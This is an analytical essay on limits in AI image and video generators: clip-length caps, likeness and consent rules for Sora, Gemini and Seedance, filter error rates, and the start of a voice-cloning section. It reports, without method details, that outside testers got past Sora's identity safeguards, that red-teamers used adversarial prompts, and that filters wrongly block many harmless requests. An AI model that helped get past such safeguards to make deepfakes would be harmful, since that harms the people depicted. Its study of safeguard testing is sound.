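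Before 2022, people made fake intimate images with Photoshop, face-swapping software and apps such as DeepNude. These tools demanded more skill than the first open diffusion models or gave less realistic and less flexible results, so the new models probably added a good deal of risk. American reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. That rise is consistent with a large marginal risk, but the reports also cover things like grooming guides, and the totals do not identify the tools. A new open image model in 2026 adds much less risk, because abusers already have older ones that work.

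Kapoor and colleagues designed the test for deciding whether to release a model openly. It also works for a hosted product if we ask how much more abuse there would be if the company removed its limit, with open models as available as they are today. That increase is the limit's net reduction, *P* × (1 − *d*).

A catalogue of downloadable models can show that people have alternatives, but not how many would use them, so it can establish only that *d*, the displacement rate, could be high. The test also gives different results for different products. Removing a limit on still images may add little misuse if nudify sites already serve the same customers, while removing one from a video model with no equally capable open alternative may add more. The same question applies to limits on voice cloning, because open voice models are available.

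### Hardware, and the step from "available" to "used"

Running a good open model at home takes more than an ordinary computer. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* gives a minimum of about 64 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full version of FLUX.2, or 18 to 20 for a compressed version, which still requires a high-end gaming card. The smallest FLUX.2 model needs about 13 gigabytes, or 6 when compressed, which many gaming computers have.

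The best video models are larger still. H3 has 33 billion parameters, which at the usual two bytes each take up 66 gigabytes of memory, and running the model requires more. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, which take up 960 gigabytes. Compression can shrink models several-fold, but one of MAGI-2's size will still be too large for nearly every home computer, even if Sand.ai publishes the weights.

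Hardware is an obstacle to running the newest models for a teenager with a laptop or a phone. It hardly hinders a business, which can rent the machines and spread the cost over thousands of customers. The argument that open-weight models make limits irrelevant therefore depends heavily on nudify services and similar websites. Without them, a limit on hosted products would leave casual abusers to use older, weaker models or get hardware they don't own.

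The download figures leave a similar gap, because they don't show how much each model was used. Hawkins and colleagues' total of 14.9 million averages about 430 downloads per variant, but the top 100 variants alone account for 1.4 million. Someone may have downloaded hundreds of models and used few of them, or made thousands of pictures from one. The public collection also doesn't match what many casual abusers want. It consists mostly of actresses, singers and other well-known women, so a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate won't find her there. That student would have to train an adapter or go to a nudify service, and Civitai's download counts don't show how many would.

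The argument is also hard to reconcile with abusers' use of a popular hosted product that allowed misuse. From December 2025, users of X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok. Ding and colleagues also cite reporting by *Wired* that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of women into pictures of them in bikinis. By that December, Stable Diffusion had been public for more than three years, and nudify apps had existed for at least six. If open models had made hosted products irrelevant, few people would have had a reason to use Grok for this.

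Some of those users would surely have gone to another tool if Grok had refused, and defenders of the irrelevance argument can reply that they used Grok only because it was the easiest to reach. But that would mean convenience affects which tool people choose, and it wouldn't show how many would have made the extra effort to use another.

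## Caps on clip length and resolution

Defenders and critics of capability limits both tend to assume that companies impose them to prevent abuse. A third view is that many caps on clip length and resolution result mainly from computing costs, pricing and picture quality, and that companies call them safety measures only afterwards, if at all.

A cap on clip length or resolution directly reduces computing costs, so saving money is the obvious explanation for it. That doesn't explain every limit, though. A company that refuses to animate photographs of strangers turns away willing customers and also has to pay for the filters.

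### Caps since 2024

OpenAI released Sora in December 2024 with a maximum clip length of 20 seconds and a resolution of 1080p (full high definition). The *Sora System Card* (2024) gives both figures in its product description, not among the safety measures, which included filters, a minimum age of 18 and restrictions on uploading pictures of people. OpenAI recognised that realistic video could help with impersonation and misinformation, and it responded by blocking likenesses of well-known public figures and marking videos as AI-generated, but did not propose shorter clips.

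When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it promised generous free use "subject to compute constraints" and said it might later charge for extra videos if demand exceeded its computing capacity (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). It also limited how many videos teenagers would see in their feed each day, and presented that limit as protection for their wellbeing. By the time OpenAI announced Sora's closure, free users got 10-second clips, subscribers at $20 a month got 15 seconds at 720p, and subscribers at $200 a month got 25 seconds at 1080p, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Reserving the longest clips for paying customers could be a precaution, since they are easier to trace, but the simpler explanation is that OpenAI charged more for clips that cost more to generate.

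Google's Gemini Omni Flash fits the cost view less well. When Google launched it in May 2026 with a 10-second cap, the company said it had chosen the cap to make the tool easier to deploy to a broad range of consumers, not because of a technical limitation of the model, as eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026) reports. Google did not link the cap to abuse, but it did give a safety reason for withholding tools for changing speech and audio at the same launch while it tested them further.

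Google raised the cap to 15 seconds in November. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced the longer clips together with a 30% price cut. According to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), only subscribers to Ultra, the top plan, can make them in the Gemini app so far, but Google Vids offers them at no extra cost.

Clip length varies widely among other services. Google's older model Veo typically makes eight-second clips (Gangwar, *Google Vids is making it easier to create longer clips with Veo*, 2026). The video service Higgsfield increased its video length from about one minute to more than ten (gen-ai.news, *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10*, 2026). In its official examples, the open-weight model Wan 2.1 generates 81 frames at 16 frames per second, or just over five seconds of video (Cui, Wu and Zhang, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). This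 is a default that people who run the model themselves can change.

| Date | Product | Longest single clip | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sora | 20 seconds, up to 1080p | None reported |
| Early 2025 | Wan 2.1 (open weights) | About 5 seconds by default | None reported |
| March 2026 | Sora 2, free | 10 seconds | Limited computing, for free use in general |
| March 2026 | Sora 2, $20 plan | 15 seconds, 720p | None reported |
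| March 2026 | Sora 2 Pro, $200 plan | 25 seconds, 1080p | None reported |
| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash | 10 seconds | Easier to deploy to consumers |
| June 2026 | Veo in Google Vids | 8 seconds, extendable by 8 | None reported |
| October 2026 | Higgsfield | Over 10 minutes | Earlier cap: difficulty of keeping long scenes consistent |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | None reported |

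This history supports the claim that cost and convenience set the caps, but not the claim that companies later relabel them as safety measures, since neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have done so.

Resolution is hardly a restriction for still images any more. Runway announced in November that customers on any paid plan could use the Kling 4.0 image model to make pictures at up to 8K, 16 times as many pixels as 1080p (*Product Updates & Changelog*, 2026).

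### What a longer clip costs

Sora is a diffusion model built on a transformer. It divides a video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a short time. A standard transformer compares every block with every other, so a clip of *n* blocks requires about *n*² comparisons, and doubling the clip's length quadruples that number.

Resolution has the same effect. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so the 25-second 1080p clip on OpenAI's $200 plan had 3.75 times as many pixels as the 15-second 720p clip on its $20 plan. A standard transformer would need about 14 times as many comparisons to make the larger clip. Comparisons are only part of the work, and developers have ways to reduce them, so the real difference in computation was probably smaller. Google charges developers by length, and Google Cloud advertised the first Omni Flash at 10 cents per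 second of video.

Quality is another reason for companies to keep clips short. The investment firm Activant Capital says in *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* that the output of leading video models deteriorates quickly after 15 seconds. Longer clips would therefore include the models' worst footage.

The best-known estimate of Sora's costs comes from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. According to a Forbes video on Dailymotion, he calculated that a 10-second clip costs about $1.30, based on about 40 minutes of work by a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, at a rental price of just under $2 an hour. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told Forbes that the figure seemed reasonable, though it depended on which version of Sora people used.

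OpenAI was charging outside developers $1 for such a clip, and app users less. Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* reports that app users got ten extra clips for that price, so if Mathivanan was right, OpenAI lost about 90 cents on each one. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, wrote in October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable". Users could then make 30 free clips a day, and Peebles warned that OpenAI would have to lower this limit to avoid running out of GPUs. The limit was about five by the time OpenAI announced the closure.

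Estimates of the total cost are much less reliable. Forbes put it at about $15 million a day, and Activant Capital repeats the figure. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* cautions that it depends on "several moving targets", including the number of users and videos. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 for each of the million people who used Sora daily at its peak. The Wall Street Journal later reported a loss of about $1 million a day, which Kotaku traces to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Forbes estimated a cost and the Journal reported a loss, and for different months, but the Journal's figure is easier to believe because it doesn't require such heavy use.

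OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, citing the demand for computing in a statement quoted by 80 Level. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* adds that Sora was using a lot of computing when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Journal also reported pressure from copyright problems and from worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

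Misuse of the app ended when it closed in April, though OpenAI had not cited misuse as a reason for closing it. A limit that a company adopts to save money can therefore reduce abuse by accident. But such a limit is unreliable protection, because the company will lift it when the finances change, as Google did when it launched a cheaper model with longer clips.

### Which misuses a cap affects

A cap affects abusers only if they want more than it allows. For sexual deepfakes, Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 8,203 videos from a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual images. They treated all of them as sexual deepfakes after a manual check of 200 found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

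Three-quarters of the videos ran between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and the median was 5.90. A cap of 8 or 10 seconds in every generator would not have changed most of them. Only 7.3%, or about 600 videos, ran longer than 15 seconds. The researchers also found 15,902 fake sexual images on the board, which a length cap would not affect, so a 15-second cap could have affected at most 2.5% of the material. It would have shortened those videos but not necessarily prevented them.

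We can't infer from these durations how long the makers wanted their videos to be. Cui and colleagues point out that the durations match the default settings of popular models, and that longer clips take disproportionately more time and computing. The videos might well have been longer if the tools had produced 30 seconds as easily. But the makers evidently considered five seconds worth posting, and a short video may hurt a victim as much as a long one.

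Resolution matters just as little for this kind of abuse, because a face is recognisable in a small picture. In a 360p video, which most people would now call blurry, a face half the height of the frame is 180 pixels tall.

A few seconds are also enough to show a politician apparently saying something outrageous or collapsing on a stage. News programmes routinely quote politicians for less than ten seconds at a time. A cap would more seriously hinder someone faking an entire speech, or a continuous recording such as security-camera footage, in which a cut would look suspicious. For Sora, OpenAI dealt with election deception by using a filter based on what a clip showed, which can stop a five-second clip where a length cap cannot. In a test on about 500 artificial prompts, the filter caught 98% of the deceptive ones.

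A cap on the length of each audio output would do little to prevent phone fraud, because people on the phone mostly speak in short turns.

The generators in the table are too slow to impersonate someone live on a video call. By the Forbes estimate, Sora needed eight to ten minutes on four GPUs to make ten seconds of video. Live impersonation is the one misuse that a strict length cap would plainly rule out, because the false face has to respond for as long as the call lasts. But it requires software that alters a camera's picture almost instantly, and a cap in a clip generator doesn't affect that software. If a hosted product offered this kind of live video, a limit on session length could be useful.

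### Joining and upscaling

Most caps apply to each clip separately, and anyone with editing software can join several clips. Higgsfield's users did this before the company raised its cap, although characters and scenery often changed from one clip to the next. Viewers are used to cuts in edited video, so the joins matter mainly to someone who wants an unbroken shot.

Several companies now sell longer sequences as a feature. Google says in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* that users can extend a clip in steps of 10 seconds, up to a total of 40. The model uses up to 10 seconds of the existing footage to make the new part match. The same release can upscale video from 720p to 4K. These features are further evidence that Google doesn't regard its 10-second cap as a safety measure, since it would be strange for the company to sell a way around one.

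Upscaling also weakens resolution limits in open-weight models. MiniMax left the component that raises resolution out of its public release of H3, but upscaling software is widely available elsewhere. The detail it adds is partly invented, which might matter to someone examining supposed evidence but would hardly matter to the victim of a sexual deepfake.

### What would show that a cap works

A fair test would require a company to change only the cap, then compare the rate of abusive clips before and after. The test would also have to check for the same abuse in other tools. There is no known published measurement of this kind for length or resolution caps.

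Google's November release could provide a partial test, since the Gemini app gave 15-second clips only to Ultra subscribers. Google could calculate:

**effect of the higher cap = change in abuse rate among Ultra subscribers − change among other subscribers**

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a news story that inspires imitators. But Ultra subscribers also got a model with more natural speech and more consistent characters, so the result would combine the effects of longer clips and better ones. A cleaner test would give some users of the same model a 10-second cap and others a 15-second cap.

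Researchers outside the companies can check the lengths of abusive clips for signs that a cap restrains abusers. If it does, the clips should cluster just below the cap and get longer when the company raises it. The 4chan videos cluster around the default lengths of popular models, which suggests that people mostly accept the default. This doesn't show whether a shorter default would have led anyone to make fewer videos.

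Some indirect evidence suggests that cost affects the form abuse takes. Through an API, a video clip from the Wan 2.7 models costs about 17 times as much as an image, and Cui and colleagues think most producers stick to images because video is more demanding. The expense of video may therefore have reduced the number of fake videos without much reducing the number of victims, because an abuser could make a picture of the same person instead.

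Short clips may also help by making it cheaper to screen what users generate. Sora's child-safety classifiers examined two frames per second, or 40 frames for a 20-second clip and 1,200 for a ten-minute one. A company with a fixed screening budget could check short clips more thoroughly, though neither OpenAI nor Google has given this as a reason for a cap.

Limits on the number of clips could do more than limits on their length. The most prolific producer that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan made 780 items in 41 days, or about 19 a day. Sora's original free allowance of 30 clips a day would not have slowed such a person, but the later allowance of about five would have, at least until they paid for more or opened another account.

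## Limits on depicting real people in images and video

Likeness limits restrict the use of a real person's face, so they directly address fake intimate images and political deception. A cap on clip length doesn't prevent most sexual deepfakes, because a few seconds of a recognisable face are enough to hurt someone. Likeness limits are harder to set, though, because many people have good reasons to depict real people, such as animating a family photograph or mocking a president. Since 2022 the main companies have repeatedly changed which depictions they allow.

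### From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT images

Besides blocking celebrity names, OpenAI initially made DALL-E 2 reject uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces. In September 2022 it lifted the ban on these uploads, saying that its safety system had improved. It let users edit pictures of people who had consented, but relied on the users' word for that consent.

Other companies had mixed reasons for their limits. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people at all because it had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, rather than because of deepfakes. When Google brought back pictures of people that August, it still excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. Midjourney, an image service, began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024 because of the coming presidential election.

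When OpenAI released the first version of Sora in December 2024, it let only some users upload pictures or videos of people, and said it would monitor them closely. Artists who had tried Sora early valued the feature, so the company ran a pilot before deciding whether to extend it. OpenAI also used software to rewrite prompts to remove the names of public figures.

The pilot excluded pictures of minors, and OpenAI enforced this with a classifier that estimates whether a person is under 18. In a test, the classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children (2.1%) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults (2.6%). OpenAI acknowledged that such models may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, which would lead to more wrongful refusals for adults in those groups.

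OpenAI loosened its limits in March 2025 with a new image generator in ChatGPT. Public figures now had to fill out a form to opt out of appearing in its pictures, according to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Google loosened its rule that October, when a new image release for Gemini began to produce realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, among others.

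### Sora 2's consent check

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with much stricter rules than it had for images made in ChatGPT. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI blocked text prompts for public figures and restricted uploads of videos and of images showing photorealistic people. When CJR asked why the two products differed, OpenAI cited the added risks of highly realistic video and sound.

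Real people could appear only through a feature called cameo, which OpenAI later renamed characters. They had to opt in, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company verified them by video and audio. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they chose who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts.

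Someone who agrees to appear has not agreed to every possible video, though. According to *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, some people who had shared their likenesses saw videos of themselves shouting racial slurs or appearing in material for fetish accounts. By March 2026, OpenAI offered an optional stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

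### What a 1.6% miss rate means

Before the launch, OpenAI tested how well its filters would catch sexual content. Its red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, gathered thousands of adversarial prompts for several kinds of prohibited material. OpenAI ran the prompts through a version of the model that complies with any request, graded the resulting videos and measured how many of them its filters would block.

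For sexual content that used a real person's likeness, OpenAI reports that the filters blocked 98.40% of violating videos and allowed 97.60% of harmless ones. Without a likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 96.20%. A stricter filter usually blocks more abuse but also more harmless videos, so it is surprising that the filters did better on both measures when the content used a likeness. The two sets of test videos may have differed in difficulty. The system card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

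A 98.40% success rate means that in a million attempts like those in the test, 16,000 sexual videos of real people would get through. But the red-teamers wrote their prompts to defeat the filters, and a casual abuser who types an obvious request would probably fail more often. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many such videos Sora's users made.

A determined abuser can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, 43 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, because

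**1 − 0.984⁴³ ≈ 0.50**

A filter that catches one request will usually catch a similar one, so real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also penalised users who broke its rules. Closing abusers' accounts quickly may therefore matter as much as slightly improving the filter.

The abuser also had to get another person's likeness into Sora before the sexual-content filter came into play. If the two safeguards fail independently,

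**abusive videos = attempts × share that pass the consent check × share that pass the content filter**

If one attempt in ten got past the consent check, a million attempts would yield 1,600 abusive videos instead of 16,000. The real number could be higher, because someone skilled enough to defeat the first safeguard may also be better than average at defeating the second.

OpenAI's test did not measure the consent check. The system card does not report how often impostors could register someone else's face, or how often public figures were depicted despite the block on names. The only available results on these failures come from outside OpenAI.

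### Outside tests

Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, got past Sora's identity safeguards within 24 hours of the launch. According to TIME, it succeeded with every likeness it tried, including those of chief executives and entertainers. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in showing that such safeguards fail, but OpenAI did not deny the result. It replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to get past the safeguards.

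Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said "any smart 10th grader" could figure out the tools. The disagreement over how much skill is required matters because a consent check that only experts can defeat would still stop most of the impulsive abusers whom friction is meant to deter. Reality Defender showed that specialists could defeat the check but did not test whether an ordinary teenager could.

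In autumn 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used ordinary requests instead, asking six generators to show fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review describes the results for five of them.

| Generator | Result for the public figures |
|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all fifteen |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
| Gemini | Very restrictive at first, then allowed several, including Biden and Trump, after Google's October release |
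| ChatGPT | Allowed about half |
| Sora | Refused everyone whose consented likeness the tester had not tagged |

Sora's limit worked well here, though fifteen people is a small sample. If each straightforward request had an 18% chance of getting through, the limit would still block all fifteen about one time in twenty.

The other rows show that a user who couldn't get a picture of a politician at a protest from Sora could get one from Grok or Meta AI without downloading a model or learning anything new. The Tow Center did not observe whether people switched, but switching takes so little effort that one company's limit on public figures may prevent few fakes overall, much as blocking a single pirate site achieved little.

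A likeness limit also can't prevent a fake news event that shows only invented people. For *OpenAI’s Sora*, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked Sora to make videos of 20 false claims that had circulated between 24 September and 10 October 2025. Sora made videos for 16 of them, or 80%. NewsGuard had left out claims that directly involved named public officials, because OpenAI said it blocked those, so the result doesn't measure how often the likeness limit fails. It shows that much political and social deception doesn't need to depict a famous person.

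All three tests date from Sora 2's first weeks, and OpenAI soon changed the rules.

### Bryan Cranston and the dead celebrities

The first disputes concerned actors and dead celebrities. Accounts of them often confuse OpenAI's rule for people's likenesses with its rule for copyrighted material. Tom’s Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* reports that OpenAI originally let celebrities opt out of Sora 2, then switched to requiring their consent. But according to the Sora 2 system card, living people already had to opt in at launch. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* reports that the opt-out policy applied to media companies that wanted to keep their copyrighted material out of Sora, and that OpenAI reversed it within days.

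Sora users made videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had not opted in, so this was a failure to enforce an existing limit. Cranston took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and in October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union and others in Hollywood. The statement promised "strengthened guardrails" for people who do not opt in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI did not explain what would change. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but it gave no before-and-after failure rates that would let outsiders check.

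OpenAI's assurances about consent covered only living people. Users made videos of Michael Jackson stealing chicken nuggets and of Martin Luther King Jr. altering his "I Have a Dream" speech. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged fans to stop sending her fakes of her father. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reports that OpenAI agreed to take down the videos of King after his estate complained. OpenAI also blocked further use of his likeness.

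OpenAI restricted clips of Martin Luther King Jr. but did not extend the restriction to every historical figure. It cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, while giving estates a say. In practice, protection depends on whether a dead person has an estate that notices the videos and objects. Clips of John F. Kennedy and Stephen Hawking were circulating after OpenAI had restricted those of King.

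### Photographs of other people

In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the rule that had protected people who never used Sora, letting users turn uploaded photographs of other people into videos if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that the company wanted people to be able to make videos from photographs of family and friends. Sora still blocked depictions of public figures unless they had opted in.

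The new rule dropped the original check's requirement that the person depicted take part. The person making the video only had to declare that they had permission. A declaration doesn't stop someone willing to lie, but it may discourage someone who hadn't thought about consent and give the company grounds for a ban.

OpenAI compensated by applying stricter content filters to these videos than to those made with consented characters, and even stricter ones when a photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. Its announcement gives no test results for either set of filters. In the earlier example, a consent check that stopped nine attempts in ten held the total to 1,600 abusive videos per million attempts. If the new declaration stopped nobody, the content filter could miss no more than 0.16% of attempts, a tenth of the rate in the 2025 test, to keep the total that low.

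OpenAI announced Sora's closure the day after it published the rule, so there was little time to observe the rule's effects. The people whose photographs others could now upload had no say in the change.

### Seedance and the film studios

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, faced the same questions with its video generator Seedance 2.0. It opened the model for testing on its Chinese platform Jimeng in February 2026. Two days later Pan Tianhong, a popular technology presenter, showed that Seedance could recreate his voice and office from a single photograph. He called the results "terrifying", and his video drew millions of views.

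ByteDance restricted the feature within days, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. Jimeng began blocking uploads of celebrities' faces and requiring users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves. A Jimeng staff member said the aim was "a healthy and sustainable media environment".

Disney, Netflix and other Hollywood studios then sent ByteDance legal warnings, after a fake clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral and Seedance users made videos of copyrighted characters. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, as reported in Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, demanded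 that ByteDance shut the model down. In their letter, which Blackburn's office published in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, they argued mainly on intellectual property grounds.

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. The Decoder reported that it shelved the launch while lawyers dealt with the complaints and engineers built new filters. Paying customers in China said the filters caused trouble even with harmless prompts.

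ByteDance released the international version in stages through its video editor CapCut, starting in late March and reaching the United States on 7 April. This time it blocked users from making videos from any image or video that contained a real face, famous or not. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes this as a restriction for the "initial rollout", which leaves room to relax it later. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that some testers could still produce characters that evoked a real person without exactly reproducing them.

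ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. The model accepts up to 30 reference images at once (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026), which makes the rule on what those images may show more important. On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced an agreement on safeguards for ByteDance's image and video generators. MPA head Charles Rivkin said the two sides had worked for months on "meaningful guardrails" (Knapp, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, 2026).

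The same month, Deadline reported research finding that Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* applies the finding to fakes of Cruise and Pitt as well. But WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief on the Deadline report, doesn't name the researchers or give the number of attempts or the share blocked. The result is encouraging, but without those figures it can't be compared with OpenAI's 98.40%. Testing requests for Tom Cruise also doesn't show whether the model would animate a stranger's photograph.

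ByteDance and the MPA have not disclosed the safeguards in their agreement. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that this makes them impossible to assess from outside and easy to loosen quietly.

### Whether copyright pressure did more than safety policy

The timing of each change gives some indication of what drove it.

| Change | Direction | What came with it or just before |
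|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024: only some users may upload people | Strict at launch | OpenAI's own testing |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025: public figures allowed unless they opt out | Looser | A new image model |
| Sora 2, September 2025: real people only with their own consent | Strict at launch | OpenAI's own testing |
| Gemini, October 2025: realistic public figures allowed | Looser | A new image release |
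| Sora 2, October 2025: King blocked, stronger safeguards promised | Tighter | Complaints from King's estate, Cranston, agencies and the union |
| Seedance 2.0, February 2026: celebrity faces blocked, identity check added | Tighter | A presenter's viral demonstration |
| Sora, March 2026: photographs of others allowed on the user's word | Looser | OpenAI's wish to widen creative use |
| Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, March 2026: no real faces in uploads | Tighter | The studios' legal threats |

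In these cases, companies set strict limits on their own initiative only at a product's launch. Later, they tightened limits only after outsiders complained, but loosened them by their own choice. Eight changes are too few to establish a rule, and a company may have been planning a change before anyone complained. Still, the pattern suggests that a safety policy often weakens after launch unless someone with influence objects.

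Only part of that pressure concerned copyright, which protects works such as films and their characters but doesn't give people ownership of their faces. Cranston, the talent agencies and King's estate objected to the use of a person's likeness, which in the United States falls mainly under the right of publicity. *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that some states have no such right. OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the agencies support the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised copying.

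Copyright had its clearest effect on Seedance. The presenter's demonstration led to new rules in China, but only the studios' threats delayed the worldwide launch. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned actors' likenesses as well as characters, so the two kinds of complaint overlapped. With Sora 2, OpenAI's own safety policy did more than copyright to protect people's likenesses. The policy already required living people's consent before any studio complained, and it made Sora the most restrictive generator in the Tow Center's test.

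Rights holders also can't be relied on to protect other people. A studio wants to protect its characters and stars, and a filter that recognises Spider-Man and Tom Cruise would satisfy it. Private people benefit only if the company picks a broader measure, as ByteDance did when it blocked all real faces in CapCut. ByteDance may have done so because detecting a face is easier than determining whether it is famous. If it later becomes able to recognise celebrities reliably, it could satisfy the studios and still let users upload images of everyone else.

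### Costs to satire, journalism and ordinary users

Politicians were using AI video by the autumn of 2025. Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, released an advertisement that showed him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted videos that portrayed JD Vance as a cartoonish oaf. Under a consent rule like Sora 2's, Cuomo could make his advertisement because he could consent to the use of his own likeness, but Newsom would have needed Vance's permission. Such a rule stops politicians from mocking their opponents, though not from flattering themselves, even when no viewer could mistake the video for real footage.

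Governments in the United States would have difficulty imposing such a broad rule. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* explains that courts apply their most demanding test to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, with exceptions for categories such as fraud and defamation. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies in the same way, so OpenAI could refuse satire that a legislature could not ban. Jang's objection to letting AI companies decide what people may create therefore has some merit, particularly if all the popular services adopt the same rule. An opt-out form doesn't address this objection well, because a politician can use it to avoid ridicule as easily as to prevent deception.

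Journalists and documentary makers face a related problem, because a filter can check a clip but not how someone will present it. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which could be part of a legitimate creative work or spread as false evidence of a real event. A block on King's likeness would prevent a film-maker from reconstructing an unrecorded meeting of the civil rights movement, even if the reconstruction were clearly labelled. It also spares reporters some of the work of debunking fakes of him.

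Filters also refuse ordinary users by mistake, and even a small error rate can affect many of them. Suppose people make a million requests involving a real person's likeness, and 1% of those requests are for sexual content. If the rates from OpenAI's test applied, the filter would have the following effect.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10,000 | 9,840 | 160 |
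| Harmless content | 990,000 | 23,760 | 966,240 |

About 71% of the blocked requests would be harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Most of these users would be briefly irritated and try again, but any one of the 160 videos that got through could harm its victim for years. This difference supports a strict filter for sexual content, but gives much weaker support to a general ban on depicting real people, which would also stop a parent from animating a birthday photograph.

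### Celebrities and private people

Limits on depicting real people differ in whom they protect. Blocking a list of names protects only the people on it. An opt-out form helps people who know it exists and have reason to think others will generate pictures of them. Blocking uploads of real faces or requiring the depicted person's consent protects everyone.

The list and the form suit celebrities best, and celebrities also have more ways to complain. Cranston had a union that could negotiate with OpenAI, and King had an estate. Meta AI's only refusal in the Tow Center's test was for Taylor Swift. The test doesn't show why, but fame evidently did not protect the fourteen others, most of whom are also well known.

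The argument for strict limits is strongest for private people, whom name lists and opt-out forms help least. Limits on public figures are controversial because they can restrict satire, but satire has little to do with private people. There is hardly any public interest in letting a stranger make a realistic video of a schoolteacher without her knowledge. Private people's protection depends on how a product handles uploaded photographs, and OpenAI relaxed its rule on these in 2022 and again in 2026.

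People depicted without their consent may also never learn that they need to complain. OpenAI showed people who had registered a likeness in Sora every video that used it, including drafts. In describing the March 2026 rule, OpenAI mentions no such notice for people in uploaded photographs. A user could therefore falsely declare that someone had consented and make a video of her, and she might not find out unless the user shared it.

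## Limits on voice cloning

OpenAI let Sora's users animate photographs of other people if they said they had permission, but it was far stricter about voices. It withheld its voice-cloning tool from nearly everyone for about three years, then opened it only to selected customers. During that time, smaller companies sold voice cloning to anyone who ticked a box, and several developers published models that run on a home computer. Comparing these approaches helps show what one company's limits can achieve when others don't adopt them.

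### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict how different speakers would say a given text. To clone a voice, it needs only a 15-second sample and its transcript, with no extra training for each person. Like most image generators, it works by diffusion.

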